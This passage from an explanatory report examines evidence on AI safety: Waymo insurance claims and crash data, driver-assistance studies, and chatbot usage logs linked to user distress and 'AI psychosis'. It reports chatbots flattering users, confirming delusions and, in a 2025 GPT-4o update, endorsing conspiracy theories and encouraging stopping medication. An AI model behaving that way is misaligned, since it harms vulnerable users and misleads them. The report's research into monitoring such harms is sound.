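Waymo (2024) defines the newer cars as 2018–2021 models with features such as automatic emergency braking. The comparison with them in the second row helps show whether Waymo's cars look safe only because the average car on the road is old. Based on the two rows, the newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims than the average car, which is far too small a difference to explain Waymo's result.

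If the human rate was still about 3.26, human drivers would have had about 82 property damage claims over that distance, and an 88% reduction would leave about ten. Because a count of ten is subject to chance variation, the true reduction could be between about 78% and 94%.

*Initial Indications* objects that the first study's estimate of human mileage may be inaccurate. If people drove further than Swiss Re assumed, their real claim rate was lower. But they would have had to drive four times as far as assumed to erase the difference in the first study, and about eight times as far to erase an 88% difference.

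Waymo's involvement is harder to dismiss. The company supplied the claims and miles for its side of the comparison, published the second study itself, and benefits from a good result. The 25.3 million miles studied are about an eighth of the 200 million that Waymo had passed by February 2026. Its more recent results count crashes instead of claims. In its June 2026 update, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than its human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta.

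### An independent count of crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has checked Waymo's record using different data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies testing or running automated vehicles must send to the federal road safety agency. It compares these with police reports on human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

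The team removed duplicates from the federal reports, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police.

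Without that last step, Waymo would have appeared to crash more often than human drivers. Driverless Waymos had 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. Counting only the 64 crashes that a person might have reported lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28, 68% below the human rate.

The team used judgement to exclude crashes as too minor, and police were involved in 16% of those it excluded. If that share also holds for driverless Waymos, adding the police-involved crashes back would give about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

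The mix of cities could also have distorted the comparison, since Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often. The fourth column below applies each city's human crash rate to Waymo's own mileage there:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | −76% |
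| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 192 | −67% |

The total hardly changes, so the mix of cities does not explain the result. Waymo's advantage may be smaller in San Francisco partly because the benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Matching by zip code, as Swiss Re did, handles this better.

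Injury crashes were 81% less common for Waymo, but nearly half of its 64 crashed cars were empty. Having nobody inside to hurt is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. The human drivers had 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, and at that rate they would have had about 1.1 in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Reliably detecting even a halving of the risk would take more than a billion miles.

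### When the car has the system but the driver may not use it

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studies insurance claims on ordinary cars. For HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), Mazda listed the identification numbers of cars with each safety feature, because a car's number alone doesn't show its optional equipment. HLDI matched the list to claims data covering 11.3 million insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for a year). It adjusted for the car's model, the state, the density of vehicles in the area, and the driver's age, sex and marital status.

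Cars with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 13% fewer property damage liability claims than cars without them, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Cars with the fullest set of features had 39% fewer. They also had 21% fewer injury claims, but that difference was not statistically significant.

These results are less precise than they look. The claims don't give the type of crash, so HLDI often can't separate the effects of features that Mazda sells together. HLDI also measures claims per unit of time instead of distance. If owners with the fullest package drive less than other owners, they will have fewer claims even if the features do nothing.

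Emergency braking is normally on all the time, so having the feature is almost the same as using it. This isn't true of partial automation, which steers and keeps a following distance on the highway while the driver supervises. IIHS (2024) reports that HLDI receives claims from insurers of 85% of American private passenger vehicles, but the data don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. If a system halved the risk of a crash but was on during driving that normally produces a tenth of claims, total claims would fall by 5%.

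HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer property damage liability claims, and that adding partial automation brought no further reduction. To check for a benefit that claims data might miss, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked at police reports from 17 states, which record the type of crash and the road. Compared with Rogues without any crash avoidance features, those with only braking and warnings had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with partial automation had 62% fewer.

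At least part of the apparent benefit of partial automation in the Rogue was probably due to its headlights. The reduction was just as large on slow roads, which served as a negative control because drivers have little reason to switch the system on there. Cicchino then found that the difference was greatest in the dark, and that the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

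Claims rates can also hide rare but serious harm. On 31 March 2026, US investigators concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system contributed to two fatal crashes, as Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports. Two crashes won't noticeably change the claims rate, because most claims are for bumps in parking lots.

### How claims can mislead

Liability claims depend on fault. If a robotaxi brakes sharply for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the claim will usually be against the driver behind. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. A count based on fault therefore probably exaggerates the overall reduction in crashes. This may be one reason Waymo's advantage is 88% in claims data but 68% in crash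 reports.

Other errors could push the result either way:

| Problem | Likely effect on Waymo's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| Uninsured drivers' crashes are missing from the human benchmark | Too small, if those drivers crash more than average |
| Human drivers pay cash for small damage to protect their premiums | Too small |
| The company settles small damage itself without recording a claim | Too large |
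| Video from the robotaxi discourages weak claims against it | Too large |
| People claim more readily against a large company | Too small |
| Human mileage includes freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile | Too small |
| Recent injury claims have not arrived yet | Too large |

Late claims matter most for a fast-growing fleet. About 80% of Waymo's miles in the IIHS study came from 2024, so in a claims study of the same period, most injured people would have had little time to file a claim. But even if the second Swiss Re study had missed half of the injury claims against Waymo and none of those against human drivers, the 92% reduction would have shrunk only to 84%.

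Driving conditions are harder to correct for. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody publishes the miles by time of day, so these shares don't show whether Waymo drives worse at night or just drives more at night.

The amounts insurers pay are a worse guide to harm than the number of claims. Emergency braking mostly prevents slow, cheap crashes, so the average cost of the remaining claims goes up. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter also raises the possibility that court awards could rise while injuries fall. Insurers still need payment amounts to set prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the trade association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses,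 and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones.

### Claims, police reports and federal reports

| Source | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Liability claims | Crashes that nobody reported to the police | Crashes blamed on someone else, damage settled privately, and often the type of crash |
| Police reports | The type of crash, the road and the injuries | About half of all crashes, a third of those with injuries, and most of those on private property |
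| Federal reports | Minor crashes of automated vehicles, with a description of each | Human drivers, miles driven, and details that companies black out |

The figures for unreported crashes come from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers fail to report so many crashes that police reports make them look safer than they are.

Federal crash data depend on companies to report their own crashes. Cruise, another robotaxi company, failed to report fully on a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. An injured person's insurance claim doesn't depend on the company's willingness to report. Changes in reporting rules can also affect the number of reports. In June 2025, federal regulators raised the threshold for reporting property damage, so a fall in reports after that date may not reflect safer driving, just as a jump in diagnoses after a claim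 form changes may not reflect more illness.

The most serious gap in the federal data is mileage, which companies don't have to report. The IIHS team counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles driven. They want companies to report miles every month, by place and by whether a human was supervising.

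### What other AI systems could copy

Car insurance claims are stronger evidence than medical bills, largely because the person whose car was damaged files the claim against the robotaxi, and the insurer has a reason to dispute it. A clinic writes its own bills, sometimes with help from the AI under study. Crashes are also sudden, so people usually know when the harm happened and which vehicle was involved.

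Vendors of AI scribes and coding software could easily give researchers a list of the hospitals that use their products, similar to Mazda's list of equipped cars. The insurers who blamed AI for rising hospital bills had no such list.

Insurance contracts could supply the usage counts needed to calculate claim rates. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes policies that charge according to use. A company that exaggerated its mileage would look safer but pay a higher premium, which discourages inflated counts. An insurer could likewise charge by the scan to cover medical AI.

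In September 2026, Waymo and the insurer Allianz Partners announced that they would work together on insurance, claims handling and safety research, starting in Germany (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). This could produce the first large set of European claims on driverless taxis. Its value as evidence will depend partly on whether independent researchers can check it, so the arrangement would have to include outside access to the data.

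Most AI systems' errors don't leave damage as obvious as a dented car. If software wrongly clears a patient's eye scan, the patient may never connect a later loss of sight with it. Insurance claims are likely to work best as evidence for machines such as delivery and warehouse robots, which can cause sudden harm to people who know whom to blame.

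## Usage logs of chatbots and general-purpose models

Someone who develops a delusion while talking to a chatbot doesn't file an insurance claim and may not think anything has gone wrong. The company that runs the chatbot usually has a record of the conversation, which is far more detailed than a medical bill but doesn't cover what happens to the user afterward.

### Bills, conversations and outcomes

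*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) groups the data for monitoring AI after its release into categories similar to those in the table below: where a model is deployed, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm or other effects follow.

| Record | Typical contents | What it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing data | Account, model, amount of text, time | Counts of paying accounts, growth, the date of a switch to a new model | What people talked about |
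| Conversation logs | Messages, replies, user ratings | How the model responded, and how often users showed signs of distress | What happened after the conversation |
| Evidence of outcomes | Clinical notes, deaths, incident reports | Whether someone came to harm | Usually the model, and how much the person used it |

Companies that build applications on a general-purpose model usually pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The bill normally lists the model, unlike the insurance claim for an eye scan. But it lists only the company and not the users of its product, so a companion app with 50,000 users may appear as one account. People on a free plan produce no bill. Token counts are also a poor guide to risk, because summarising one long report can take more tokens than a week of conversations about suicide.

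Ziosi and colleagues describe disclosure of usage data as limited, and they list linking the three kinds of data as an open problem.

### How software sorts conversations that nobody reads

Staff can't read millions of private messages a day, and users wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one solution from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. A language model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and the system arranges the groups into broader categories for staff to browse.

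To protect users, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is good at finding patterns nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts generating spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. Logs are strong evidence of this kind of misuse because it takes place in the conversations themselves.

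Dropping small groups can hide rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, summaries of a million sampled conversations would omit any pattern rarer than 1 in 20,000, even if the software grouped it perfectly.

More recent work starts from a definition of the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe", and also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret. After these steps, the team grouped and summarised the conversations, as Clio does.

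The model that assigns these ratings makes mistakes, as hospital coders do. Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right broad category, which is accurate enough to estimate how many people use Claude for programming, but doesn't show how accurately it would identify a harm found in one conversation in a thousand. In Sharma's study, the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and the larger model never rated the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that measure counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. If moderate cases are five times as common as severe ones, and the model rates a tenth of them as severe, the severe count will be about 50% too high.

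### What the companies found

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for ChatGPT. Sharma's team of four, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

| Sign in the log | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.07% |
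| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.15% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.15% |
| Claude confirms a delusion or invents information (severe) | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| User is in a severely vulnerable state | Claude conversations | About 0.3% |
| User appears to have adopted a distorted belief | Claude conversations | 0.048% |
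| User appears to have taken an action that went against their own values | Claude conversations | 0.018% |

These small shares represent many people because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. At that scale, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

The measured rate depends on whether one counts users or messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. The yearly share of users may also be higher than the weekly share. It would still be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but could be as high as 3.6% if they were different people each week.

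The overall rate also depends on what people use the model for. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers moved to a separate product, the overall rate would rise by about half or more, even if Claude behaved the same. Sharma and colleagues found that rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate, and they list a change in who gives ratings as one possible reason.

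Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the software flagged as potentially distorting. A company that judged safety by customer satisfaction would therefore rate these conversations as safer than average.

OpenAI also reported that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common after an update. This measures the chatbot's behaviour, not what happened to users. OpenAI used the same definitions to train the model and to score it, so the score may have improved more than behaviour the definitions don't cover. Clinicians who reviewed responses in difficult conversations for OpenAI found a smaller drop of 39% to 52% compared with an older model. They agreed with one another about whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

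### How a rare category fills with false alarms

Suppose 500 of every million weekly users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 80% of them and clears 99.9% of everyone else. It would flag 400 real cases and about 1,000 other people, who might be novelists, psychology students or people making a joke. The company would report a rate of 0.14% instead of the true 0.05%, and 71% of the flagged users would be false alarms.

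OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. The earlier formula for correcting coded outcomes can be used to work backwards from its estimate. If 700 of every million users are flagged and the classifier catches 80% of true cases, the number of true cases depends almost entirely on specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | True cases per million users | Share of flags that are correct |
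|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 875 | 100% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 750 | 86% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 250 | 29% |
| 99.93% | 700 | 0 | 0% |

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the classifier's error rates or explain whether the company corrected for them, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Sharma and colleagues call their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because users may never return to tell the chatbot what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would raise the figures. If the software wrongly found a distorted belief in 1 of every 5,000 conversations, those errors would account for about 40% of the 0.048%.

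Counting by user also makes heavy users more likely to be counted by mistake. Suppose each harmless message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false flag, and one flag is enough to count the user. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week then has a 0.1% chance of being counted that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a 1% chance. The heavier user would appear ten times as likely to be in crisis even if the two were no different.

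To check the classifier, reviewers could read 400 flagged conversations, which would give the share of correct flags to within 5 percentage points. Missed cases are harder to find. In the example above, the classifier misses 100 people per million, so reviewers would need to check about 10,000 unflagged users to find one. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, treats agreement with human judgment as central to any automated rating. Measuring that agreement on private conversations requires some people to let reviewers read theirs.

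### Whether the chatbot caused the distress

Many people are already distressed when they open a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents use chatbots for their mental health. A chatbot that helped such people would attract more of them, so its logs would contain more signs of distress.

Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. He was admitted to hospital, and seven months after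 discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a chatbot also backed up a patient's delusions, but the doctors considered it one of several factors, not the main cause. The two patients' chat logs might look much the same, because a log would record drug use only if the patient mentioned it. Even the first case is not proof, since mania often begins in early adulthood and nobody knows how the man would have done without ChatGPT. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

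*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. This is good evidence about how chatbots respond to delusions, but a study of people who are already delusional can't show how often chatbot users become delusional, however many conversations it includes.

Logs can help show who introduced an idea. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude distorted users' beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. But for privacy reasons they could analyse only one conversation at a time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk builds up over days or weeks. A classifier might rate each of 20 conversations as mild even though the user moved from curiosity to firm conviction across them.

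### Chatbots in psychiatric notes

Researchers can also look for evidence of chatbot use in patients' health records. A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by worsening delusions.

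That is 0.07% of the patients, the same figure as OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The match is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted possible symptoms among all users in a week, whatever their cause, while the Danish team counted several kinds of apparent harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years.

The Danish figure isn't a rate of harm among chatbot users either, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and probably recorded their use mainly when it seemed to matter. Only 126 patients had notes containing any of the search terms. If just one in ten patients used chatbots, there were about 5,400 users, and the notes mentioned about 2% of them. The team also found 32 patients who appeared to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. Østergaard, who led the study, thinks the 38 cases are a small fraction of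 the total. He also thinks part of the rise in such notes came from greater awareness among staff.

A larger American study found a lower rate. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28, or 0.013%. Much of the gap arises because the Danish study also counted suicidal behaviour, eating disorders and other problems. Its 11 cases of delusions were 0.020% of its patients.

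The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that the search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Besides the 28 cases, 17 had used AI with no apparent ill effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. A keyword count would therefore have given more than twice as many cases.

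In 64% of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot amplified symptoms the patient already had, and it rarely set off new ones. This fits the finding from Claude's logs that Claude mostly agreed with users' existing beliefs. The two studies used different records, chatbots and raters, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

The timing is harder to interpret. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. Cases per month rose to more than four times the earlier rate. But far more people were using ChatGPT by then, and doctors had begun to hear about "AI psychosis" and may have started asking about it.

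Doctors' impressions differ too. The Vanderbilt team began its study after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI. In Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says the wave of such patients he expected at his Boston hospital did not come. Both experiences are plausible at a rate of 1 case per 7,700 patients.

### Joining the logs to the outcomes

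Chatbot companies know who used which model, and hospitals know who was admitted, but neither has both records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. The study could show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. To judge whether the use caused the symptoms, the researchers would also need logs from similar patients who didn't get worse.

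A company could get a much better answer by releasing a new model to a random half of its users first. Suppose 0.1% of users visit a psychiatric emergency department in a given month, and the new model raises this to 0.12%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for monitoring, the company would need about 430,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Few medical AI products have that many users, but a popular chatbot has many times more. Linking users to their health records would be difficult, because it would require their consent or a trusted organisation that could match usage records to health records and release only totals.

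### Who controls the logs

Nearly all the figures from logs come from the companies that sell the chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when doing so would benefit the public. Companies can also choose which categories to measure and when to publish. The results above are unflattering enough to suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic aren't hiding everything, but outsiders can't check the rates or compare them with those of companies that publish nothing.

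The published studies also leave out much of the use of these models. Clio's original analysis excluded business customers and everyone who reached Claude through another company's software. It would therefore have missed a therapy app built on Claude, whose users may be more vulnerable than average. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some customers' conversations, and many services let users delete their own. Deletion protects privacy but can remove the evidence if someone later comes to harm.

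The largest gap in usage logs comes from open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer, so no company has a central log of their use. If a large chatbot company tightened its safeguards and some troubled users switched to an open-weight model, the company's logs would show an improvement even if those users were worse off.

### Outside access and reports from users

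One remedy is to let independent researchers work inside the company's systems. They could run their own classifier on the logs, check a sample of conversations from consenting users, and export only counts and error rates. Ziosi and colleagues discuss similar arrangements for outside testing of AI models, in which the depth of access depends on the risk. They note that nobody has settled how to give testers enough access while protecting sensitive material. They also warn that an evaluator whom the company selects and pays may not be independent, particularly if the company can block publication.

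*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm after release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji et al., 2026) describes how such reporting could work. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience to an administrator, which might be the company, a hospital that uses the product, or an outside body such as a regulator. The administrator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. The American reporting system for vaccine side effects works this way. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme for AI in mainstream use.

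Informal user reporting worked in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users complained online that ChatGPT had begun endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was widespread and easy to turn into a popular post, while a fault that affects a small group may never attract attention. They give the example of an AI scribe that makes mistakes when patients have to take a medicine on a schedule. A hospital that collected doctors' reports could spot that pattern and warn its staff.

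Like reports on medical devices, these reports need a denominator, which billing and account data can supply. Even then, news coverage can cause a sudden rise in reports, so a rise may not mean that the model has changed.

Some of the people at greatest risk won't report anything. Sharma's team found users who had acted on distorted beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. Dai and colleagues would also accept reports from users' loved ones, who may notice the change before the user does.
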